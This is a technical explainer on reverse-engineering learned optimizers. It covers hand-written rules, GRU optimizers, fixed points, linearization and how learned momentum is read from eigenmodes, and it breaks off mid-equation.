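# Reverse-engineering learned optimizers with dynamical-systems analysis

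## Learned optimizers and how the four studied ones were trained

A learned optimizer is a rule for adjusting a machine-learning model's parameters that is itself learned through training. Engineers usually write such rules by hand, and Adam, one of the best known, is a few lines of arithmetic. A learned optimizer replaces those lines with a neural network, which researchers train until the models it optimizes reach a low loss quickly. It can outperform Adam on the kind of problem it was trained on, but nobody wrote down how it works. Reverse-engineering it means working out from the trained network how it turns gradients into parameter changes. One way to do this is to treat the network as a dynamical system, whose state changes from step to step under a fixed law, and to look for the points where the state stops changing. Researchers describe the findings in terms of the hand-written rules,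 so this section explains those rules first.

### The hand-written rules

Take a single parameter $x$ of the model in training, and let $g_k$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $x$ at step $k$. Gradient descent moves $x$ against the gradient by an amount that the learning rate $\alpha$ sets:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha g_k$$

Gradient descent has no memory. Momentum adds one, a velocity $v$ that accumulates past gradients and lets them fade at a rate $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

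$$v_{k+1} = \beta v_k - \alpha g_k, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + v_{k+1}$$

If the gradient stays constant, the steps grow toward $\alpha/(1-\beta)$ times the gradient, or ten times the plain gradient descent step when $\beta = 0.9$. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the contributions largely cancel.

RMSProp keeps a different quantity in memory, a running average $s$ of the squared gradient, and divides by its square root:

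$$s_{k+1} = \gamma s_k + (1-\gamma) g_k^2, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\alpha g_k}{\sqrt{s_{k+1}} + \epsilon}$$

A parameter with large recent gradients therefore gets a smaller learning rate. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, keeps both kinds of memory. It averages the gradient and the squared gradient, and steps along their ratio:

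$$m_{k+1} = \beta_1 m_k + (1-\beta_1) g_k, \qquad s_{k+1} = \beta_2 s_k + (1-\beta_2) g_k^2$$

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha \frac{\hat m_{k+1}}{\sqrt{\hat s_{k+1}} + \epsilon}, \qquad \hat m_{k+1} = \frac{m_{k+1}}{1-\beta_1^{k+1}}, \quad \hat s_{k+1} = \frac{s_{k+1}}{1-\beta_2^{k+1}}$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. With Kingma and Ba's default settings ($\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$), the uncorrected ratio would be $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}$ at the first step, making that step about 3.2 times $\alpha$; the correction brings it back to $\alpha$. Multiplying every gradient by a constant changes the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so Adam's steps hardly depend on the scale of the loss.

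Practitioners also add gradient clipping and learning-rate schedules to these rules. Clipping reduces any gradient above a chosen size to that size, so that one extreme value cannot move the parameters too far. A schedule changes $\alpha$ with the step number, typically decreasing it, sometimes after a short warm-up in which it rises.

Momentum, RMSProp and Adam are all component-wise, meaning they apply the same formula separately to each parameter of the model. Each parameter has its own memory ($v$ for momentum, $s$ for RMSProp, $m$ and $s$ for Adam), called the optimizer state.

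### Replacing the formula with a network

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, gave learned optimizers the form that most of the later analysis assumes. They replaced the formula with a recurrent neural network, that is, a network with a hidden vector $h$ that it carries from one step to the next. The network takes the current gradient and the hidden vector, and produces a parameter change $u_k$ and a new hidden vector:

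$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k, \qquad (u_k, h_{k+1}) = M(g_k, h_k; \varphi)$$

Here $\varphi$ stands for the weights of the network $M$. The hidden vector is the optimizer state. It serves the same purpose as $v$ or $s$ in the hand-written rules, but no one decided in advance what it should store.

The weights $\varphi$ come from an outer training process, called meta-training. The loss function that the optimizer has to minimize, $f$, is the inner problem, and meta-training draws many inner problems from some distribution. It then minimizes a meta-objective, the expected loss along the whole course of an optimization of $T$ steps:

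$$\mathcal{L}(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T} w_k\, f(x_k)\right]$$

In this formula $x_k$ is the full vector of parameters, and the weight $w_k$ sets how much the loss at step $k$ counts. Each round of meta-training draws a problem, runs the network on it for some number of steps, adds up the weighted losses, and computes the gradient of that sum with respect to $\varphi$ by backpropagating through all the steps. An ordinary hand-written optimizer then adjusts $\varphi$. Andrychowicz and colleagues set every $w_k$ to 1 because a meta-objective that depends only on the final loss provides very little training signal for the earlier steps.

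Andrychowicz and colleagues used a small LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps. They applied it separately to each parameter, so one set of weights could optimize tens of thousands of parameters. It beat plain stochastic gradient descent, RMSProp, Adam and a variant of momentum, each with a tuned learning rate, on random quadratic functions and on a small digit classifier. It kept its advantage when the classifier had twice as many hidden units or a second hidden layer, but lost it when the classifier's activation function was changed from sigmoid to ReLU. A user could not have predicted from the performance curves which of these changes would be harmless. Researchers have since built learned optimizers, including VeLO and Celo2, for much larger inner problems.

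A learned optimizer in this sense differs from a mesa-optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced that term for a trained model that internally searches for whatever scores well on an objective of its own.

### The question, and why anyone wants it answered

In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan and colleagues asked what a neural network optimizer has learned when it outperforms a well-tuned baseline. The network might combine known techniques, such as momentum and clipping, or it might do something no one had thought of. They posted the paper in 2020 and published it at the NeurIPS conference in 2021.

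Better performance is compatible with either answer, so it can't show which is right. The weights alone don't help either, since a recurrent network has no term labelled "momentum" and may spread one function over many units. The parameter changes also depend on the entire history of gradients, so a table of single-step inputs and outputs would mix up the network's response to the present gradient with the effects of what it has stored from earlier ones.

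Safety is another reason to want methods for understanding learned algorithms. In *AI-GAs*, a proposal for algorithms that would themselves generate general AI, Clune (2019) argues that building a system piece by piece is probably safer, because the builders know more about what each piece does, while automatic discovery is more likely to produce a large black box. He adds that, for safety, people need to understand a powerful system at about the time it is created, and that an explanation many years later is much less useful. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) also link the interpretability of a discovered algorithm to its safety implications. They compared several ways of discovering learning algorithms and judged the neural-network algorithms almost completely uninterpretable. However, this was a subjective rating on a three-level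 scale, and they did not try the kind of analysis that Maheswaranathan and colleagues had published four years earlier. According to the ethics statement of *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), automated discovery obscures how an algorithm behaves, which makes analysis both harder and essential.

A small network that fits regression lines is useful for safety as a test case, though it isn't dangerous itself. It is simple enough that an analysis has a fair chance of succeeding, and the findings can be compared with the hand-written rules.

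### A network that receives only the gradient

For all four optimizers Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit, or GRU. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) introduced this design in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* as a simpler relative of the LSTM. With the gradient $g_k$ as its input, a GRU computes its next state in four lines:

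$$r = \sigma(W_r g_k + U_r h_k)$$

$$z = \sigma(W_z g_k + U_z h_k)$$

$$\tilde h = \tanh\big(W g_k + U (r \odot h_k)\big)$$

$$h_{k+1} = z \odot h_k + (1 - z) \odot \tilde h$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $\tilde h$ is a candidate new state. The reset gate $r$ controls how much of the old state enters the candidate, and the update gate $z$ controls how much of the old state is kept unchanged. Cho and colleagues write the equations without constant bias terms, which most software adds inside the brackets.

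A linear readout turns the state into a parameter change. It is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, with a vector of weights $w$ that meta-training finds together with the GRU's own:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + w^\top h_{k+1}$$

With the update gate held constant, the last GRU equation is a running average with decay rate $z$, the same form as Adam's $m$ and $s$. A GRU can therefore easily express something like momentum, so finding momentum in one is less surprising than finding it in an arbitrary network. The GRU's state also stays between −1 and 1 if it starts there, so no step can be larger than the sum of the absolute values of the readout weights, however large the gradient.

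The optimizer is component-wise, as in the work of Andrychowicz and colleagues. Every parameter of the inner problem has its own GRU state. All copies of the GRU use the same weights and affect one another only through the loss, which they jointly change. Each copy receives only the gradient of its parameter, not the loss, the parameter's value, the step number, or the layer to which the parameter belongs. Many learned optimizers receive far more information. OPEN, a learned optimizer for reinforcement learning that Goldie and colleagues include in their comparison, takes as inputs six running averages of the gradient, a measure of how far training has progressed, and the parameter's depth in the network. Its designers therefore supplied the information needed for momentum or a schedule. The GRU in the 2021 study has to learn during meta-training to keep any record of past gradients or elapsed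 time in its hidden state.

### Four tasks and one recipe

The study covers four tasks, and each task is a distribution of inner problems, with a separate optimizer for each. The simplest is linear regression with random data, where the loss is a quadratic bowl in five dimensions. The next is the Rosenbrock function, an old test case for optimizers with only two parameters:

$$f(x, y) = (1-x)^2 + 100\,(y - x^2)^2$$

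Its minimum lies at $(1,1)$ inside a curved valley with steep walls, so a learning rate that works on the valley floor can produce a very large step if the parameters land on a wall. In the other two tasks, the inner problem is training a neural network. One network has 8,577 parameters and classifies points from "two moons", a toy dataset of two interleaved crescents. The other is a convolutional network with 82,250 parameters that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

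These problems are small, even by the standards of 2021, because a single gradient for $\varphi$ requires a complete optimization run and then backpropagation through all of it. Earlier work had saved computation by cutting the run into pieces. Andrychowicz and colleagues, for example, ran their optimizers for 100 steps but backpropagated through 20 at a time. Such truncation biases the gradients, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues backpropagated through the full run and fixed its length at 200 steps.

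Their meta-objective was the average inner loss over those 200 steps, which is the formula above with every $w_k$ equal to 1/200. They averaged the gradient over 32 runs, passed it to Adam, and repeated this 5,000 times, for a total of 160,000 optimization runs per trained network. They also clipped the meta-gradients, multiplied the outer learning rate by 0.8 every 500 steps, and added a small penalty on large weights. The outer loop therefore used momentum, adaptive learning rates, clipping and a schedule, the same techniques they later looked for inside the GRU. This overlap is harmless because the outer loop acts on $\varphi$, and the GRU receives none of the outer loop's quantities as input. Training each network took a few hours on one core of a TPU, Google's machine-learning chip.

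For each task, the researchers selected the best-performing optimizer for analysis. The mechanisms described in later sections are therefore mostly properties of four selected networks, though the researchers report that one MNIST result recurred across several random seeds.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues are inconsistent in their appendix about the number of tasks. They describe "three distinct tasks" with deterministic gradients and give a run length of 200 steps for "all three tasks", but elsewhere in the appendix they report results for four. The count of three is probably left over from before they added MNIST. The 200-step run length very likely applies to MNIST too, since its plots also run to 200 iterations, but the remark about deterministic gradients doesn't show how they computed the gradients for MNIST.

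### What the optimizers achieved

The baselines were momentum, RMSProp and Adam. For each baseline on each task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew 2,500 hyperparameter settings at random from a grid and kept the one with the lowest average loss, the same measure they had used for meta-training. They also checked that no winning setting lay on the edge of its grid, since a better one might then have been outside it. They ran all the optimizers on 64 new random problems per task, and the learned optimizer had the lowest average loss on all four tasks.

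The baselines were tuned thoroughly and on the right measure, so careless tuning does not explain the gap. But they had less freedom than the learned optimizers, because the tuning covered only the learning rate and the decay rates of the running averages, all constant through the run, with no schedule or clipping threshold. Part of the learned optimizers' lead could come from techniques that a practitioner would have added to momentum by hand, and the comparison does not show how large that part is.

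The average loss over a run also favors early progress. Suppose one optimizer keeps the loss at 1 for ten steps and then holds it at 0.01, while another keeps it at 1 for twenty steps and then holds it at zero. Over 200 steps, their average losses are about 0.06 and 0.10, so the first optimizer scores better despite its worse final loss. A similar effect matters on linear regression, where momentum keeps lowering the loss late in the run, after the steps that contribute most to the average. Meta-training on this measure favors learned optimizers that are fast at the start, with little pressure for precision at the end. A learned optimizer's lead over momentum in average loss within 200 steps therefore does not guarantee a lower loss at the last step or beyond it.

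## The optimizer as a dynamical system: update functions, fixed points and linearization

The hand-written rules and the GRU optimizers share one form. At every step the optimizer combines its state $h$ with the current gradient $g$ into a new state $h'$, and the parameter $x$ moves by a weighted sum of the new state's entries:

$$h' = F(h, g), \qquad \Delta x = w^\top h'$$

For gradient descent, $F(h,g) = g$ and $w = -\alpha$. Momentum keeps one number in its state, with $F(h,g) = \beta h + g$ and the same $w$, so the velocity is $v = -\alpha h$. RMSProp divides the gradient by a square root. This division takes place inside $F$ because a weighted sum of the running average can't perform it. The state holds both the running average and the quotient, and $w$ selects the quotient. In the learned optimizers, $F$ is the GRU. All these rules act on each parameter separately, so it is enough to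 follow the state of a single parameter.

This form separates how the optimizer responds to a gradient in a given state from how the state changes. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* studies the response with update functions and the changes in state with fixed points.

### Update functions

Take an optimizer in some state $h$ and work out the step it would take for every possible gradient. The result is a curve, with the gradient on the horizontal axis and the parameter change on the vertical axis:

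$$\Delta x(g) = w^\top F(h, g), \qquad h \text{ held fixed}$$

The update function is the curve of the optimizer's next step against the present gradient, with the state $h$ held fixed. Earlier gradients can influence that step only through $h$, so fixing $h$ separates the response to the present gradient from the effects of earlier ones.

Gradient descent has no state, so it has only one curve, a straight line through the origin with slope $-\alpha$. Clipping at a threshold $c$ leaves the line unchanged between $-c$ and $c$ and makes it flat outside that range, at a height of $\alpha c$ on the left and $-\alpha c$ on the right.

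Momentum's update function is $\Delta x = \beta v - \alpha g$. Plotted against the gradient $g$, it is a line with the same slope as gradient descent, shifted vertically by $\beta v$, where $v$ is the stored velocity. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $v = 0.5$, the parameter moves by 0.45 even when the current gradient is zero.

RMSProp changes the slope instead:

$$\Delta x = -\frac{\alpha g}{\sqrt{\gamma s + (1-\gamma) g^2} + \epsilon}$$

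For small gradients, RMSProp's curve is nearly a line with slope $-\alpha/(\sqrt{\gamma s} + \epsilon)$. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon$ is negligible, raising $s$ from 1 to 100 reduces the steepness from about $1.05\alpha$ to $0.105\alpha$. For very large gradients, the current gradient dominates the average, and the step levels off at $\alpha/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, or about $3.2\alpha$. Clipping also produces flat ends, so telling the two rules apart requires comparing curves from several states. Only RMSProp's curve changes between states, because clipping has no state.

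The steepness at zero gradient is the effective learning rate. It counts as positive when the step goes downhill:

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}}(h) = -\,w^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial g}(h, 0)$$

The 2021 study measures the slope at zero because its learned update functions were always straight in the middle and saturated only at the extremes. The slope therefore describes the middle of the curve well, but it doesn't capture the vertical shift or the saturated ends.

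An update function is easy to plot regardless of how many units the GRU has. But each state has its own curve, and the state space has one dimension per unit, so choosing which curves to examine requires knowing which states the optimizer visits.

### Fixed points and slow points

A fixed point is a state that stays the same from one step to the next while the gradient is held at a constant value $g^*$:

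$$h^* = F(h^*, g^*)$$

When $g^* = 0$, a fixed point is a state that the optimizer's update leaves unchanged if its parameter receives no gradient. Other values of $g^*$ generally give different fixed points.

The usual way to find them comes from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, whose journal version appeared in 2013. They turned the search into a minimization problem. For a network that moves in discrete steps, the quantity to minimize is half the squared distance between a state and its successor:

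$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, g^*) - h \rVert^2$$

This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only at a fixed point. A standard minimization routine adjusts $h$ while holding the network's weights and $g^*$ fixed. Since $q$ can have many minima, Sussillo and Barak ran the search from many starting states drawn from the network's trajectories during normal operation. This keeps the search near the states the network uses, but it may miss other fixed points. They worked with continuous-time networks, where $q$ is half the squared speed of the state, and noted that the method extends easily to discrete-time networks.

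It would be simpler to run the network until it stops moving, but that leads only to attractors, which pull in all nearby states. It misses saddles, which attract along some directions and repel along others. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a system of two variables, where a dot marks a rate of change:

$$\dot x_1 = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1/2 - x_2$$

The system has attractors at $(1, 1/2)$ and $(-1, -1/2)$, with a saddle between them at the origin. Trajectories pass near the saddle and then turn toward one of the attractors. Minimizing $q$ from points on such trajectories finds all three fixed points.

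The search can also end at a slow point, where $q$ is small but not zero. In another of their examples, fixed points exist only where $(x_1 - \tfrac12)^2 = -a$, for an adjustable constant $a$. There are two for negative $a$ and none for positive $a$. If $a$ is only slightly positive, however, $q$ still has a minimum near where the fixed points disappeared, and trajectories funnel slowly through that region. Slow points matter in practice because few tasks need a perfect memory. If the state would take 10,000 steps to drift away from a slow point, the drift makes little difference to a 200-step optimization run.

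Researchers therefore have to choose how small $q$ must be for their purpose, and they usually call the points they find approximate fixed points. Sussillo and Barak set a tolerance of $10^{-30}$ when they wanted true fixed points, and accepted values up to $10^{-4}$ when they mapped a region of slow points.

### Linearization and eigenvalues

Close to a fixed point, a smooth network behaves almost like a linear one. Let $\delta = h - h^*$ be the distance from a fixed point found at zero gradient. Keeping only the first-order terms of $F$ gives

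$$\delta' \approx J\delta + b\,g, \qquad J = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}(h^*, 0), \qquad b = \frac{\partial F}{\partial g}(h^*, 0)$$

The vector $b$ describes how a gradient enters the state. The Jacobian $J$ has one row and one column per unit and describes how the state changes afterwards.

The same expansion works at a slow point, with a small constant drift added. Sussillo and Barak's conditions for it to be useful are that the linear term is larger than both the drift and the second-order term. Around a slow point, the approximation therefore holds only in a ring, far enough out for the linear term to exceed the drift and close enough in for it to exceed the second-order term. A true fixed point has no drift, so the approximation holds arbitrarily close to it.

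Along certain directions, the eigenvectors of $J$, the matrix only multiplies the state by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. Each direction evolves independently of the others and forms an eigenmode. If $J$ has a full set of eigenvectors, which is the usual case, one can follow a single gradient $g$ through the linearized optimizer. Its contribution to the parameter change $k$ steps after it arrives is

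$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\,(w^\top r_a)(\ell_a^\top b)\,g$$

Here $r_a$ is the right eigenvector of mode $a$, and $\ell_a$ is the matching left eigenvector, which measures how much of a vector lies along that mode. The factor $\ell_a^\top b$ is how strongly the gradient enters the mode, $\lambda_a^k$ is how much of it remains after $k$ steps, and $w^\top r_a$ is how strongly the readout turns the mode into a parameter change. A slow eigenvalue therefore does not guarantee a useful memory, because the mode has no effect on the parameter in this approximation if either of the other factors is zero.

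For an eigenvalue between 0 and 1, the contribution fades exponentially. Its time constant, the number of steps after which about 37% remains, is $\tau = 1/|\ln|\lambda||$.

| Eigenvalue | Time constant (steps) | Left after 10 steps | Left after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1% | almost nothing |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 35% | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 90% | 13% |
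| 0.999 | 999.5 | 99% | 82% |

A gradient's effect on the optimizer's state fades almost at once if the eigenvalue is near 0 and lasts a long time if it is near 1. Small differences near 1 have large effects, as the last two rows show. At exactly 1, the linearized state stays wherever a gradient has pushed it. Above 1, a small displacement grows and the fixed point is unstable. A negative eigenvalue makes the gradient's contribution change sign at every step.

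Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, $\rho e^{\pm i\omega}$. At each step, the state's displacement rotates by an angle $\omega$ within a plane and scales by $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\omega = \pi/10$, a gradient's contribution oscillates as it fades. A full turn takes 20 steps, and after 10 steps the contribution has about 60% of its original size and the opposite sign.

### Evidence from earlier recurrent networks

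The mathematics doesn't guarantee that a trained network's state stays near fixed points, or that the motion there explains its output. Sussillo and Barak tested this on networks trained for simple tasks. One, with 1,000 units, had to remember three bits, each of which an input pulse could set to +1 or −1. From 600 starting states they found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits, and 16 of the other 18 were saddles with a single unstable direction. They then varied the size of one input pulse. Larger pulses brought the trajectory closer to a saddle, until the network switched to the new memory. This experiment is stronger evidence than the map of fixed points alone, because changing the input changed the state as the map implied.

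A second network produced sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input that selected the frequency. For each input, the network had a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with one unstable pair of complex eigenvalues. The frequency of that pair closely matched the target, even though the state circled far from the fixed point. The linear approximation held at that distance because the linear term was at least twice the size of the second-order term for all 51 trajectories.

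The method later succeeded on a task closer to a practical application. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues studied networks that read a review word by word and judge whether it is positive or negative. They trained four kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, on each of three datasets. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the activity of single units looked unintelligible, but two or three directions together accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state.

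For each kind of network, they found about 500 approximate fixed points at zero input, with a loss below $10^{-8}$. Other thresholds gave similar results. The points lay along a single curve, roughly parallel to the readout weights, and with no input the state settled near one of them within a few steps. At the LSTM's fixed points, one eigenvalue was close to 1, with a time constant on the order of 1,000 words, and the next two modes had time constants of about 100 words. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so only a few modes could carry information from the first word to the final prediction.

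The researchers then examined how words enter the slow mode, using the factor $\ell_a^\top b$ from above with the effect of a word in place of the gradient. Words such as "great" pushed the state one way along the line, words such as "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words barely moved it. The network therefore stored a running count of positive and negative words as the state's position on the line of fixed points. The same mechanism appeared across architectures and datasets in nearly all cases.

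The linear approximation was good for one step, with an error of about 10% of the size of the state. When Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues ran it for many steps, the errors accumulated, and the linearized LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. They attribute this to the approximation, not to linear models being too weak for the task, because a linear model they trained directly came within about 3% of the LSTM. But that result also shows that the task suits the method well, because counting words is enough to solve most of it. On the IMDB movie reviews, a simple word-count model beat all four recurrent networks.

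A count doesn't depend on word order, so it can't explain how a network handles "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that shuffling the words of the test reviews lowered accuracy by about 4%. They traced the part that a count misses to words such as "not" or "extremely", which push the state off the line of fixed points for about 5 to 10 steps. While the state is off the line, the network responds differently to the next words. These excursions did not show up in the two main directions of variation, and the researchers found them only by looking for words that changed the network's sensitivity to later input. The line of fixed points was central to the computation but did not account for all of it.

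Later work has tried to make the approximation more accurate. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, trained a recurrent network together with a second network that supplies a point, ideally close to a fixed point, around which to linearize at each step. On a three-bit memory task like Sussillo and Barak's, the resulting chain of linear systems followed whole trajectories with much less error than the standard method made over single steps. The training also pushes the recurrent network toward dynamics that are easy to linearize, so the method can't be used to analyze an already trained optimizer. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) instead builds a simpler nonlinear model from the motion on low-dimensional surfaces that attract the state and are tangent to the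 eigenspaces at a fixed point.

### The Hartman–Grobman theorem

Smith and colleagues cite the Hartman–Grobman theorem as the method's theoretical support. It concerns a smooth map with a smooth inverse, such as $h \mapsto F(h, 0)$ near a fixed point where $J$ has no zero eigenvalue. The theorem also requires that no eigenvalue of $J$ has absolute value one, or in other words that none lies on the unit circle in the complex plane. *Hyperbolic Dynamical Systems* (2008) calls a fixed point of this kind hyperbolic. Under these conditions, some neighborhood of the fixed point has a continuous change of coordinates $\psi$, with a continuous inverse, that turns the nonlinear map into its linear part:

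$$\psi\big(F(h, 0)\big) = J\,\psi(h)$$

Near the fixed point, the nonlinear system has the same pattern of attraction and repulsion as the linear one, although the pattern may be stretched and bent.

The maps $h' = h - h^3$ and $h' = h + h^3$ show why the condition on eigenvalues is necessary. Both have a fixed point at zero with eigenvalue 1, but the first attracts nearby states and the second repels them. Stability here depends on the cubic term, which the linearization drops.

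Even when the condition holds, the theorem doesn't say how large the neighborhood is. Also, $\psi$ need not be differentiable, as *Percolation on hierarchical lattices* (2026) points out in its statement of the theorem, so it need not preserve the speed at which states decay. For example, the change of coordinates $\psi(h) = \operatorname{sign}(h)\,|h|^{p}$ with $p = \ln 0.5/\ln 0.9 \approx 6.6$ turns the linear map $h' = 0.9h$ into $h' = 0.5h$, although their time constants are 9.5 and 1.4 steps, so maps that are equivalent under the theorem can have very different memory lengths. The time constants in the table rest instead on the ordinary first-order expansion, whose error shrinks faster than the distance from the fixed point.

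A line of fixed points also falls outside the theorem, because every state on the line maps to itself and the eigenvalue along it is therefore exactly 1. The sentiment networks came very close to this case, with approximate fixed points and an eigenvalue near 1. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the problem with non-hyperbolic points but say it has not seemed to cause major problems in practice. They also say that the method as a whole is not guaranteed to work. The main reason to trust it is therefore its record on networks where researchers could check the answer, and even there the linear approximation fails far enough from the fixed points.

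### A one-unit example

An optimizer with a single unit is small enough to work through by hand:

$$h' = \tanh(0.9h + g), \qquad \Delta x = -0.1\,h'$$

We first hold the gradient at zero, so a fixed point must satisfy $h = \tanh(0.9h)$. For any nonzero $h$, $|\tanh(0.9h)| < 0.9|h|$, so the only solution is $h^* = 0$. Minimizing $q$ would also find this point, since $q$ falls from about 0.003 at $h = 0.5$ to about 0.00005 at $h = 0.1$ and zero at $h = 0$.

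The derivative of $\tanh(z)$ is $1 - \tanh^2(z)$, which gives the Jacobian, here a single number:

$$J = 0.9\,\big(1 - \tanh^2(0.9h + g)\big)$$

At $h = 0$ and $g = 0$ this is 0.9, which gives a time constant of 9.5 steps. The update function in the resting state is $\Delta x = -0.1\tanh(g)$. Its slope at zero gradient is $-0.1$, so the effective learning rate is 0.1.

Now hold the gradient at 0.5 and start from $h = 0$. The state takes the values 0.462, 0.724, 0.818, 0.844, 0.851 and 0.853, and then hardly changes. Substituting the last value back in confirms that it is a fixed point to three decimals:

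$$\tanh(0.9 \times 0.853 + 0.5) = \tanh(1.268) \approx 0.853$$

The Jacobian at this point is $0.9 \times (1 - 0.853^2) \approx 0.245$. The linear approximation made at rest, $h' \approx 0.9h + g$, would put the fixed point at 5, which $\tanh$ cannot reach, so the search for fixed points has to be repeated for each value of the held gradient.

To get the effective learning rate at the new fixed point, keep the state at 0.853 and vary the gradient again. The update function is now

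$$\Delta x = -0.1\,\tanh(0.768 + g)$$

At $g = 0$ it gives a step of $-0.1 \times 0.646$, or about $-0.065$. The effective learning rate is

$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.646^2) \approx 0.058$$

The definition uses the slope at zero gradient, even though a gradient of 0.5 produced this state. At $g = 0.5$ the curve is even flatter, with a steepness of $0.1 \times (1 - 0.853^2) \approx 0.027$.

As in the GRU, the bounded state limits the size of a step, here to 0.1 in either direction. From the resting state, a gradient of 1 produces a step of about $-0.076$, and a gradient of 10 produces one just short of $-0.1$.

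## How momentum appears in a learned optimizer

Close to its resting state, the one-unit optimizer behaves as ordinary momentum. Replacing $\tanh$ with its linear part gives $h' = 0.9h + g$, and writing $v = -0.1h$ turns this into

$$v' = 0.9\,v - 0.1\,g, \qquad \Delta x = v'$$

This is the momentum rule with a decay rate of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. The same change of variables works for a network with many units, but it produces one velocity per eigenmode. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used it to translate the Jacobians of their trained GRUs into decay rates and learning rates, and concluded that the networks had learned momentum.

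### One velocity per eigenmode

The derivation starts from the linear approximation around a fixed point $h^*$ at zero gradient, with $\delta = h - h^*$:

$$\delta' \approx J\delta + b\,g, \qquad \Delta x = w^\top h^* + w^\top \delta'$$

Suppose $J$ has a full set of eigenvectors, and scale them so that $\ell_a^\top r_a = 1$ for every mode $a$. The number $s_a = \ell_a^\top \delta$ then measures how far the state lies from the fixed point along mode $a$. Multiplying the first equation by $\ell_a^\top$ and using $\ell_a^\top J = \lambda_a \ell_a^\top$ gives

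$$s_a' = \lambda_a s_a + (\ell_a^\top b)\,g$$

The equations for the units were coupled, but these are not: each mode accumulates gradients on its own and forgets them at the rate $\lambda_a$. However, $s_a$ is a position in state space, and momentum's velocity is a change in the parameter. The readout converts one into the other. Since $\delta = \sum_a s_a r_a$, mode $a$ contributes $v_a = (w^\top r_a)\,s_a$ to the step. Multiplying the equation for $s_a$ by $w^\top r_a$ gives the final form:

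$$v_a' = \lambda_a v_a - \alpha_a g, \qquad \alpha_a = -(w^\top r_a)(\ell_a^\top b)$$

$$\Delta x = w^\top h^* + \sum_a v_a'$$

Every mode follows the momentum rule, with its eigenvalue as the decay rate and $\alpha_a$ as the learning rate. The leftover constant $w^\top h^*$ is the step the optimizer takes at rest. It must be close to zero in a good optimizer, because otherwise the parameter would drift by the same amount at every step, even at the minimum of the loss.

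The modes' learning rates sum to $-w^\top b$, the effective learning rate at the fixed point. This sum describes only the immediate response to a gradient. If the gradient stays constant, the velocity of mode $a$ grows toward $-\alpha_a g/(1-\lambda_a)$, so a slow mode can eventually move the parameter more per step than a fast mode with a larger learning rate. For example, a mode with $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ eventually moves the parameter by 0.2 times the gradient per step, compared with 0.125 times for a mode with $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$.

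The form also allows behavior that isn't normally called momentum. Complex eigenvalues make the velocity oscillate, and a negative $\alpha_a$ makes the mode push the parameter uphill.

### The learning rate of a mode

Eigenvectors have no natural length, so making $r_a$ ten times longer and $\ell_a$ ten times shorter leaves the mode unchanged. This divides the input projection $\ell_a^\top b$ by ten and multiplies the readout projection $w^\top r_a$ by ten, so their product stays the same. The product is therefore a property of the optimizer, while either projection alone depends on how the eigenvectors are scaled.

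In their appendix, Maheswaranathan and colleagues define a mode's learning rate as the input projection alone. Taken literally, this means a mode could have a large learning rate even if it contributed nothing to the readout. Fixing the length of the left eigenvectors would make this learning rate unique up to a sign or phase, but it still would not be a step size for the parameter.

The calculation of the modes' learning rates probably included the readout, because for one optimizer the main mode's learning rate matched the best learning rate for hand-written momentum. Momentum's learning rate is a step size, so the input projection alone could match it only by coincidence.

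The lead author's code also fits this reading. Maheswaranathan is an author of *Reverse Engineering Neural Networks (RENN)*, a Google Research package for analyzing recurrent networks. One optimizer in Google's *Source code for renn.metaopt.models* (2020) keeps several velocities, each with its own learning rate and decay rate, and adds them with equal weight. It has no separate readout weights, so it can reproduce a linearized GRU only if each learning rate already includes the readout projection. But the module doesn't include the step that extracts learning rates from a trained network, and the package may differ from the code that produced the published plots.

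Unlike the published equations, the package's recurrent optimizer adds a bias to the readout and multiplies the result by a constant, 0.001 by default. The constant scales every $\alpha_a$, and the bias affects only the step at rest.

The appendix also contains a sign error. Its equation for the modes, written here with $y = U^\top h$ for the state in left-eigenvector coordinates and $B$ for the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, reads

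$$y' = y^* + B\,(y + y^*) + a\,g$$

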